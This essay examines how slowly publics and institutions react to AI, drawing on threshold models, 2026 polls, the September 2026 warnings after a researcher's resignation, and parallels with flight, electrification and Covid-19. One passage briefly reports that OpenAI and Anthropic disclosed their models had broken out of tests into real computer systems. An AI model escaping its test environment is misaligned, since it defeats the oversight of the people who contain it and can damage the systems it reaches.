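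Grace agrees that social pressure makes people too slow to react, but she doesn't think it paralyses them. In her experience, one person casually asks whether anyone can smell smoke, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each small sign of concern makes the next one easier. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew this way. It started with a few worried scientists and led to national bans on some aerosol gases and agreed limits on experiments, without any single event that convinced everybody.

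Speaking up too early can hurt a person's reputation. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a forum post, urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence, to announce that AGI might be near. The writer soon retracted it, apologised for being "rash and ill-conceived" and told readers to think less of the writer's future opinions. But the writer also retracted it because they had come to doubt that an alarm would lead to a careful, coordinated effort.

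Yudkowsky predicted that any general panic before AGI would start with something like a Hollywood film and concern relatively trivial dangers, and that prominent heads of AI research groups would still be mocking fears of extinction. The panic of September 2026 started with a researcher's resignation and concerned extinction, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly favoured pacing AI development. These events fit Grace's account of escalating concern better than Yudkowsky's account of near-constant paralysis. But he allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, so he could still be right that people reacted too late.

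### How a small difference can start or stop a mass movement

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a more precise account of why groups sometimes stay still and sometimes move all at once. In its model, each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, while someone with a threshold of 30 joins in once 30 others have.

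Suppose 100 people are all worried about AI, but each will say so in public only after a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, then the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else's stayed the same, the first person would still speak, but nobody would join in because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. The number of speakers would fall from 100 to one, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51.

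| People already speaking | People willing to speak (thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99) | People willing to speak (thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

The movement grows as long as more people are willing to speak than are already speaking. In the right-hand column it stops at one speaker, because nobody else is willing. If an outsider persuaded one more person to speak, the remaining 98 would follow.

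An observer who counted speakers would conclude that one group was alarmed and the other was indifferent, although their members feel almost exactly the same. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an example in which calm is even more misleading. If every member has a threshold of 1, meaning they will act once one other person has, they are all eager to act, but nobody ever does because nobody will go first.

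Real people are less mechanical than this, and Macy and Evtushenko tested what happens when they sometimes act too early or too late. They replaced the fixed rule with a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

Here *T* is a person's threshold and *L* is the share of the group already acting, both as percentages, and *m* sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. If *m* is 0.2 (one of the values used) and one person in 100 is speaking, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of speaking at the next step. The chance falls to 14% for a threshold of 10 and about 1 in 18,000 for a threshold of 50. In the group that was stuck at one speaker, an average of about four people would speak at the next step, which is enough to get past the missing threshold.

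A little randomness in individuals made the groups' behaviour more predictable, because the outcome no longer depended on one person. The effect was stronger in larger groups. Randomness could also start a movement in a group that had too few people willing to go first. In a country the size of the United States, the absence of one person should rarely delay a public reaction for long, but the exact date of the reaction may depend on chance.

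The model gives a reason to expect part of a normalcy overhang to close suddenly. As AI improves, people's worry may rise and their thresholds may fall a little each month without any visible effect, until one more statement sets off many others. But the model covers only what people are willing to do, not whether they are right, and a mistaken belief can spread in the same way as a correct one.

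### Focusing events and fading attention

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, visible event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. Thomas Birkland added in *After Disaster* (1997) that such events are fairly rare and are harmful or potentially harmful. For example, Congress had failed for years to agree on an oil pollution law before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed one in 1990.

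A focusing event can prompt action without revealing anything new. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Americans had already heard about its hydrogen bomb and its test of an intercontinental missile. Sputnik made Soviet progress hard to ignore, even though the satellite was harmless and an American admiral dismissed it as a lump of iron that almost anyone could launch. Within a year Congress passed a law that put large sums into scientific education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The United States responded by speeding up, so a similar shock about AI could lead to a faster race instead of more caution.

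Attention can also fade before it achieves much. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, who are confident that a determined effort will solve it. Enthusiasm falls when people learn what they would have to give up for a solution, and many become discouraged or bored. Another issue then replaces it in the news, though the laws and agencies created in the meantime often remain.

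Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that do not directly hurt most people, that arise from arrangements many people benefit from, and that soon stop being exciting. Fears about advanced AI fit the first two conditions fairly well. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 56% of Americans used AI at least weekly in early October, seven points more than in December 2025. The third condition fits less well, because each striking new result or accident can put AI back in the news.

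### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He warned that AI systems would soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything", according to Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for solving the problem, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

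Little of this was new, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving similar warnings for years and other researchers had resigned over safety. Yet Coxon's posts had 28 times as many views as those in which Jan Leike announced his resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his rank can't explain the difference.

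Events over the summer probably made people more receptive to Coxon's accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Those incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than a resignation does, because they involved harm. Coxon gave people an alarming explanation of what they meant, and he had given up a job at one of the companies he was accusing. His accusation was also blunter than most earlier ones, which may account for some of the extra attention.

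Others quickly joined in. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling for deliberately slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, endorsed it. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ted Lieu, who already supported strict controls, were among the first to respond. VandeHei and Allen reported that by the afternoon of 9 September even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

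This sequence resembles Granovetter's model, in which those with the most to lose join once others have made it safer. But politicians who had read the same posts might have reacted the same way without watching one another. A better test would have been to ask people, before and after 8 September, how many of their colleagues or neighbours they thought were worried about AI. If they had underestimated the number in August and guessed about right in late September, while their own worry stayed the same, the news would have worked mainly by revealing other people's opinions.

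President Donald Trump did not join in. On 11 September he said he had no concerns about extinction but worried about losing the AI race. He later called the fears a hoax.

More than half of the views Coxon's posts received in their first five days came in the first night. The posts had about 100 million views after that night, 142 million by 10 September and 169 million by 13 September. These figures don't measure how many people followed the story, since one person can see a post many times and, by 13 September, many were following the story elsewhere. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies' calls for slower development and more oversight (Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

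### What the polls measured

The polls taken that month found a great deal of worry, though some headlines exaggerated it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported on a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Those in the last group may not be terrified, since they saw only a moderate risk at an unstated date.

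The ten-point difference between this poll and one from October 2025, which found 53%, may come entirely from the wording, though SmarterArticles presents it as evidence that belief in extinction had risen. The earlier survey asked whether the destruction of humanity was likely, and the later one asked whether there was a risk of it. A person who puts the chance at 15% could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

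Three organisations repeated their own questions, so their results are better evidence of change. Reuters and Ipsos had asked about AI's effect on society in August. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, repeated a question from March. Navigator Research compared September with early October, and for some groups with December 2025. It measured net favourability, the percentage with a favourable view of AI minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

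| Measure | Earlier | September | Early October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August) | 39% | – |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% | – |
| Net favourability, all Americans (Navigator) | – | −9 | +1 |
| Net favourability, Republicans (Navigator) | +17 (December) | −1 | +15 |
| Net favourability, men aged 55 and over (Navigator) | +10 (December) | −10 | +12 |

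The first two rows barely change. Reuters and Ipsos recorded their highest negative figure since March, but the 3-point rise is within the margin of error of a single poll. People's expectations about AI in their own lives did not worsen between March and late September, even though 73% were then at least somewhat concerned about human survival. These answers can be consistent, because someone can find AI useful every day and still fear what it will lead to.

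Navigator Research found a much larger swing, mostly among groups that had liked AI before. Republicans and older men turned against AI in September, but by the first days of October their opinions had returned almost exactly to where they were in December. Part of this may be chance, since net figures for subgroups vary from poll to poll, but the swing among Republicans is probably too large for chance to explain all of it.

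AI's net favourability rose by 16 points among Republicans. If they made up about 40% of the sample, it rose by about 6 points among everyone else. If a surge of attention had faded everywhere, favourability would have risen by similar amounts in all groups. Trump's dismissal of the fears is a plausible reason for the difference.

Grace describes how, once a fear becomes associated with one political side, people on that side can express it without embarrassment, while people on the other side risk disapproval from those whose opinion matters most to them. In Granovetter's terms, people may count only members of their own side when they decide whether enough others have spoken. A movement can then spread through one party without reaching the other. The longer trend is consistent with such a split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*,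 the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

September's warnings may have changed what many Americans felt or were willing to say about AI. But these polls are poor evidence that the warnings closed the normalcy overhang, because they measure favourability, not expectations or plans. Someone whose view of AI improved in October might have decided that it was progressing slowly, or that it was progressing fast and would cure diseases. A panel that repeats its forecasts, such as LEAP, could detect a change in expectations by comparing answers to the same questions from before and after September.

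A few insiders seem to have changed their plans. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly preparing for emergencies and that some had looked at property in the countryside. Most of the public went on using AI as before. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half the British public used AI every week despite their worries. Continued use is weak evidence of inaction, though, because giving up a chatbot would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

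SmarterArticles goes further, claiming that nothing happened in response to the warnings. Its main evidence is a London protest against AI that drew about 300 people and a Gallup survey of sixteen national worries that did not include AI. The protest was in February 2026 and the survey in March, so neither can show how people reacted in September.

### Votes and a lawsuit in November

On 3 November, American voters did act against the AI industry. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. Voters sided against the data centres almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). That article lists electricity and water bills and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

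These reasons have little to do with what AI can do. A person who thought chatbots were useless could vote against a data centre because it would raise her electricity bill, and a person who expected superintelligence by 2030 could vote the same way to slow AI down, so we can't tell from the result which reason voters had. VandeHei and Allen had described a strong backlash against data centres before Coxon's warning became national news, and many of the measures were probably already on their way to the ballot by then. Local costs are therefore the most likely main cause, although the warnings may have added some votes.

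Researchers could estimate the effect of the warnings by comparing these results with votes on data centres earlier in 2026, and with votes on warehouses or other large buildings that also bring noise and traffic. If opposition to data centres rose sharply after September but opposition to warehouses did not, fear of AI would be a more plausible cause. Whatever voters' motives were, the restrictions could slow AI progress slightly by making it harder to add computing power, or they could just move construction elsewhere.

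The lawsuit that followed on 12 November is more directly about AI's abilities. The consumer rights group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

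A few organisations can bring a lawsuit without much public support, so this one is weak evidence of how most Americans' expectations have changed. Public demand for limits is broad but milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

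The lawsuit and the bills introduced in Congress could outlast the public's interest, as Downs would expect. Judges and congressional committees set their own timetables, and a company leader's warning can still be used as evidence after most people have forgotten it. In early October, 83% of Americans did not know who Amodei was.

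## Historical parallels: flight, electricity and the start of Covid-19

People who think the world is unprepared for AI often compare the present with earlier times when most people were slow to notice or act on a large change. In three well-documented cases, the public took years to believe that the Wright brothers could fly, American factories took decades to make good use of electricity, and governments took weeks to act on what they already knew about Covid-19.

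### Flight: years of disbelief

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made four flights in a powered aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds. The brothers telegraphed their father and asked him to tell the press, but the *Dayton Journal* declined the story because it considered the flights too short to be important, according to the Durango Herald. Much of what other papers printed was fanciful or wrong, according to East Carolina University. The Norfolk *Virginian-Pilot*, for example, described a three-mile flight.

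The Wrights spent the next two years improving the machine at a field outside Dayton. At first it flew badly. In June 1904 Scientific American reported a trial before a few spectators in which the aeroplane rose from its track, flew a short distance and dropped, breaking its propellers. But on 5 October 1905 it flew 39 kilometres and came down only because it ran out of fuel.

When a Paris journal published the brothers' own list of these flights, the editors of *Scientific American* did not believe it. Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) reprints parts of the editors' January 1906 article. Samuel Langley, a professor with government funding, had never managed to launch his man-carrying machine, and his experimental model had never flown more than a mile. The editors thought reporters should have noticed somebody flying for half an hour over Dayton, a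 fairly large town. They also wondered why the Wrights wanted to sell their invention to the French government when their own was the obvious buyer. According to Historic Wings, the editors did not know that the brothers had already written to officials in Washington, who had shown no interest.

The argument about reporters was reasonable, but the editors overestimated how reliably the press would cover real flights. Suppose they had initially thought there was a 20% chance that the Wrights were telling the truth. If reporters would have covered real flights 95% of the time, the lack of coverage lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would have covered them only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 13%, which is high enough to justify writing a few letters to Dayton.

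Scientific American's editors changed their minds about the Wright brothers' flights in twelve weeks, after writing to witnesses who confirmed them. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), published in the magazine on 7 April, relayed the brothers' statement that they had made 160 flights averaging a mile each.

Others doubted the Wrights for longer. In February 1906 an editorial in the Paris edition of the *New York Herald*, quoted by Science 2.0, declared that the brothers "are in fact either fliers or liars". The Wrights gave doubters little evidence. They feared rivals would copy the design, so while they looked for buyers they let nobody watch a flight or even see the aeroplane without a signed contract. They did not fly at all between October 1905 and May 1908.

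An outsider could still have found good evidence. Amos Root, who published a magazine for beekeepers, had watched Wilbur Wright fly a full circle in September 1904 and described it to his readers the following January. Passengers on the tram line beside the field could see the flights too. But few people interested in aviation read about beekeeping, and anyone who heard the story second-hand also knew of inventors who had falsely claimed to fly.

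The doubt ended quickly once the Wrights flew in public. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans in France, and thousands of people came to see his later flights. Orville flew for the US Army at Fort Myer, Virginia, in September. Ernest Archdeacon, a French patron of aviation and one of the loudest sceptics, publicly admitted he had been wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes Orville's later remark that "scarcely anyone believed in it until he had actually seen it".

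The length of this expectation lag depends on the starting date. The public came to believe in powered flight four years and eight months after Kitty Hawk, but less than three years after the Wrights had a machine that could stay up until its fuel ran out. For most of that time people lacked access to the evidence, so the case is a poor guide to how they treat evidence they can easily check. The delay also had few consequences for most people, because hardly anyone in 1906 apart from war ministries and rival inventors had to make a decision that depended on whether aeroplanes worked.

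### Electricity: decades between belief and use

Electric motors took a long time to change manufacturing, even though nobody doubted that they worked. The economist Paul David used this history in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats his figures for the turn of the century. Two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

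The table shows the motors' share of factory power and two measures of productivity in US manufacturing. The productivity figures and most of the shares come from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), and the 1919 share comes from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
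|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year during the twenty years in which electric motors went from rare to the main source of power, and by more than 5% a year over the next ten. Output per unit of capital (buildings and equipment) fell until 1919 and then rose by half.

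The reason lies in how factories used power. In a steam-driven factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling for the length of each floor. Leather belts from the shafts drove the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if workers were using only one machine. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

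The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In textile mills, a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. From the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then switch off idle groups, which typically saved 20% to 25% of their coal. But fuel for power made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving cut the total cost by less than 1%.

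The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Because the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts, they could put up lighter buildings and use the space overhead for cranes. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20% or 30%, and sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

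Some manufacturers knew this in 1901, but the rest waited until the 1920s. David and Wright's main explanation is that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven factory can make a shirt for 80 cents in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory can make it for 60 cents, plus 30 cents per shirt to pay for the building and machines. An entrepreneur starting from nothing will choose the electric design, since he would have to pay for a building and machines either way. But the owner of an existing steam factory has already paid for his, so he is better off carrying on at 80 cents than switching at 90. He will rebuild when the old plant wears out, or when electricity becomes cheap enough to make switching worthwhile.

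Electricity did become much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, when factories could buy it from large regional power companies instead of running their own generators. According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, the capacity of electric motors in factories rose from 15.6 million to 33.8 million horsepower between 1919 and 1929, and motors running on purchased electricity accounted for about 70% of the increase. The capacity of the factories' own engines, turbines and water wheels hardly changed.

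Redesigned factories explain only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but higher wages also affected all of them. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, which is better evidence that electricity contributed.

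Electric motors took about 36 years to reach a share of one half, counting from the first factory motor in 1883. Expectations were not the main obstacle. By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to take over for large machines, and one, G. S. Dunn, was confident that it would soon drive even very small ones. An investor who agreed with Dunn would have been right about the technology, but would have lost money by counting on a leap in productivity by 1910, because it had not yet come.

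### Covid-19: weeks of delay on known facts

The pandemic is the fastest of the three cases. On 20 January 2020 Chinese officials confirmed that the new coronavirus was spreading between people, and three days later they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. On 24 January a paper in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, described 41 of the first patients, six of whom had died. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January. By mid-February China's disease control agency had analysed more than 44,000 confirmed cases and found that 2.3% of patients had died.

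The case counts in the table come from the WHO's daily reports. The S&P 500 is an index of the share prices of large American companies.

| Date in 2020 | Confirmed cases worldwide | Confirmed cases outside China | S&P 500 at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 7,800 | 82 | 3,284 |
| 19 February | 75,200 | 920 | 3,386 |
| 11 March | 118,300 | 37,400 | 2,741 |
| 23 March | 333,000 | 251,000 | 2,237 |

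The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February, almost four weeks after the Wuhan lockdown. Over the next five weeks it fell by 34%.

Investors in mid-February may have been taking the facts into account. More than half of the 920 cases outside China were on one cruise ship, the *Diamond Princess*. Excluding the ship, cases outside China had grown less than fivefold in three weeks, slow enough to suggest that tracing and isolating patients might work, as it had against the related disease SARS in 2003. The low count was misleading, partly because few countries were testing widely. Then Italy found more than 200 cases within a few days, and on 24 February the index fell by more than 3%.

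The delay after that is harder to defend. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and that only the timing was uncertain. She said she had warned her children that their lives might be severely disrupted. The next day President Trump said the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and on 16 March Trump asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people.

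Twenty days passed between Messonnier's warning and that request. Confirmed cases outside China doubled about every four days between 19 February and 11 March. At that rate, an outbreak would grow 32-fold in 20 days. Some of the growth came from more testing, so the true factor was probably smaller. The disease agency's experts had no expectation lag by late February, so the remaining delay was action lag and institutional lag, though the president may not have believed them.

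Share prices also show that a sudden correction can go too far. By 18 August the S&P 500 was above its February record, after governments and central banks had spent enormous sums to support the economy. An investor who held shares all year did better than one who sold in mid-March and waited for the pandemic to end.

### Shumer's comparison with February 2020

Matt Shumer compared AI to the start of Covid-19 in an essay viewed more than 70 million times within weeks. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), a version shortened for *Fortune* magazine, asks readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and recalls that the world changed in about three weeks. He believed that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

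Most of his evidence came from his own work. He would describe an app to an AI model, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product. He expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and others who work on screens to have the same experience within one to five years, and thought AI might have the underlying ability by the end of 2026. His advice was mild by comparison, telling people to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day, save some money and be careful about taking on debt.

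Several critics objected that AI can't spread as a virus does. Pavón points out in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI's adoption depends on markets, regulation, procurement and questions of liability. The economics writer James Pethokoukis adds in his newsletter *AI anxiety* that fewer than one in five US business establishments were using AI at the time. Coogan argues in *AI Is Not Covid* that AI's effects will also be uneven. Anyone could catch Covid, but a surgeon's patients still want him to operate, and it's not clear what a schoolteacher should do differently after hearing about AI that writes software.

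Events since February support this objection. Covid closed offices and schools within three weeks, but ten months after Shumer's essay, AI has still had no large effect on employment. His own forecast of one to five years is 17 to 87 times as long as the three weeks in his comparison. Many people can adjust gradually over that time, so the gap is less likely to close suddenly, though it still could.

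Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, attacks the evidence instead. Shumer gave no data to show that AI could write complex apps without errors. He also cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they were based on a 50% success rate and on coding tasks. Marcus was right that a 50% horizon shows little about reliability. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most of its researchers' longer tasks without help. But they had improved a great deal since March, so Shumer was right about the direction of change, and Marcus granted that something had recently changed.

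Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a similarly titled reply to Shumer's essay, complain that opening with a pandemic was bound to frighten people, whatever Shumer intended. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone. They think that fear makes people miss opportunities and pushes legislators to restrict AI, and that much of the behaviour of 2020 was the wrong response even to a pandemic. Their objection is about the comparison's effects, not its accuracy. Most readers would also lose very little by following the essay's advice if Shumer turned out to be wrong.

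The comparison supports only a narrower point about how people dismiss warnings. In February 2020, many people rejected a warning about Covid-19 because it sounded odd, without looking at the evidence, and some people treat warnings about AI the same way. To learn whether this is a reason to take warnings about AI more seriously, we also need to look at predictions that sounded odd and were wrong.

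### Technologies that fell short or came late

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines and a much longer lifespan. Nuclear power now supplies a little under a fifth of American electricity, and customers still pay for it by the kilowatt-hour.

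The nuclear industry's defenders later said that Strauss had meant fusion, on which his agency was doing secret research. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no support for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He replied that such cheap power might be near and that he hoped to live to see it. A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

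Others in the industry disagreed with Strauss. The president of one electricity company called the idea a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power stations, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the idea a delusion. But William Laurence, a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter at *The New York Times*, spread the phrase in articles and a book. The public therefore heard one prominent official's hopes, while people who knew the costs expected much less.

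Forecasts about self-driving cars came from people who were building them and investing heavily in them. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing services by 2021, but it shut down its main self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area and with a few hundred cars.

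Engineers got driverless cars to handle ordinary roads fairly quickly, but rare situations and the difficulty of proving the cars safe caused delays. In the United States, about 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would cover *m* miles without a death would be *e*^(−1.1*m*/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 270 million miles. A company would have to drive about that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. In the 2010s, even the leading companies had covered only a small fraction of that distance.

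Strauss's forecast about the price of nuclear power is still wrong seventy years later, but the carmakers were wrong mainly about the date. By 2025, Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several cities. Someone who dismissed self-driving cars in 2020 because the promises had failed would have had an expectation lag a few years later.

Critics of Shumer's essay brought up such cases. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* mentions self-driving cars and radiology. Although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, hospitals are still hiring them.

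### Remembering only the warnings that came true

People looking for parallels to a present warning more easily recall past warnings that came true. People retell the story of how the Wright brothers were doubted because the brothers could fly, but few remember the inventors whom editors doubted in the same years and who never flew.

The effect on a list of examples can be large. Imagine 100 strange-sounding warnings, of which 10 come true. If people remember eight of those ten and nine of the other 90, then 47% of the 17 warnings they remember will have come true. Someone who judged the next warning by the remembered cases would give it nearly an even chance, when its real chance is one in ten.

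Dismissal by experts or the public is weak evidence that a warning is true. It counts in the warning's favor only if people dismiss a larger share of true warnings than of false ones. If 10 of 100 warnings were true, and people dismissed eight of those and 81 of the 90 false ones, then about 9% of the dismissed warnings would be true, slightly less than the 10% for all warnings.

Sceptics also select their examples. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) names nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as threats that were supposed to destroy civilisation but have not, and adds fears about AI to the list. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues similarly, citing 1960s predictions of famine and 1970s claims that the world, which now has about eight billion people, could not support four billion.

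Any list of past warnings of human extinction will contain only warnings that didn't come true, however likely extinction was, because nobody would be left to record one that did. People also prevented some of the predicted disasters. Farmers, for example, avoided much of the predicted famine by planting new high-yield crops that scientists had developed partly for that purpose.

It can also be hard to decide whether a warning failed. CSIS counts as another false alarm a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because it puts the Covid-19 death toll at 7 million in three years. That is roughly how many deaths countries reported, but the WHO estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was at least close.

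A fairer method is to choose the list before looking at the outcomes. For Covid-19, a natural list is the five international health emergencies the WHO had declared before 2020: swine flu in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Ebola again in 2019. None had closed offices and schools worldwide. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With *s* = 0 and *n* = 5, the estimated chance that the next emergency would cause such closures is 1 in 7.

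On 30 January 2020, a person who knew only that the WHO had declared an emergency had good reason to think that life would probably go on as normal. She also had good reason to buy extra food and put off a cruise, because a one-in-seven chance of worldwide disruption is high enough to justify such small precautions. She should then have raised her estimate a great deal after the spread in Italy and Messonnier's statement. By this reasoning, people who panicked in January deserve less credit than they usually get, and officials who were still waiting in March deserve more blame.

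No such natural list exists for AI. A list of every technology that prominent people expected to transform society within a decade or two would include nuclear power and self-driving cars, and its record would be poor. Including early AI research would make the record worse, since Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But most numerical forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 were too low. These recent forecasts are more relevant to what AI will be able to do next year, while the longer list is more relevant to when AI will change most people's lives, the kind of change Strauss and the carmakers were trying to predict.

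### How far the parallels reach

AI companies, like the Wrights, keep some of the best evidence to themselves. But anyone can try the models on sale, and outsiders confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, whereas the Wrights spent years in secrecy. The larger difference is that Wilbur's flight at Le Mans settled the question people had been asking, whether he could fly, while an accountant can't predict from any single AI result what her job will be like in 2032.

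Like electrification, AI requires firms to reorganise work before the largest gains appear. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a mill that only swapped its steam engine for an electric motor. But the firm does not have to wait for a building to wear out, and its supplier can send it a better model overnight. Motors also changed slowly enough for engineers to plan a factory around them, whereas a firm that redesigns its work around this year's AI may find the design out of date before it has finished. These differences could speed up adoption, because starting again is cheaper, or delay it, because waiting for the next model seems sensible.

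The closest parallel with Covid-19 is that when something doubles at regular intervals, each week of waiting does more harm than the week before. People who underestimate exponential growth will tend to wait too long. But by March 2020 officials mostly agreed on what was happening and knew measures that would slow the spread, such as keeping people apart, whereas experts on AI disagree about both the danger and the remedy. An official who delays acting on AI may be waiting for an answer that nobody has yet, so it is harder to call the delay action lag.

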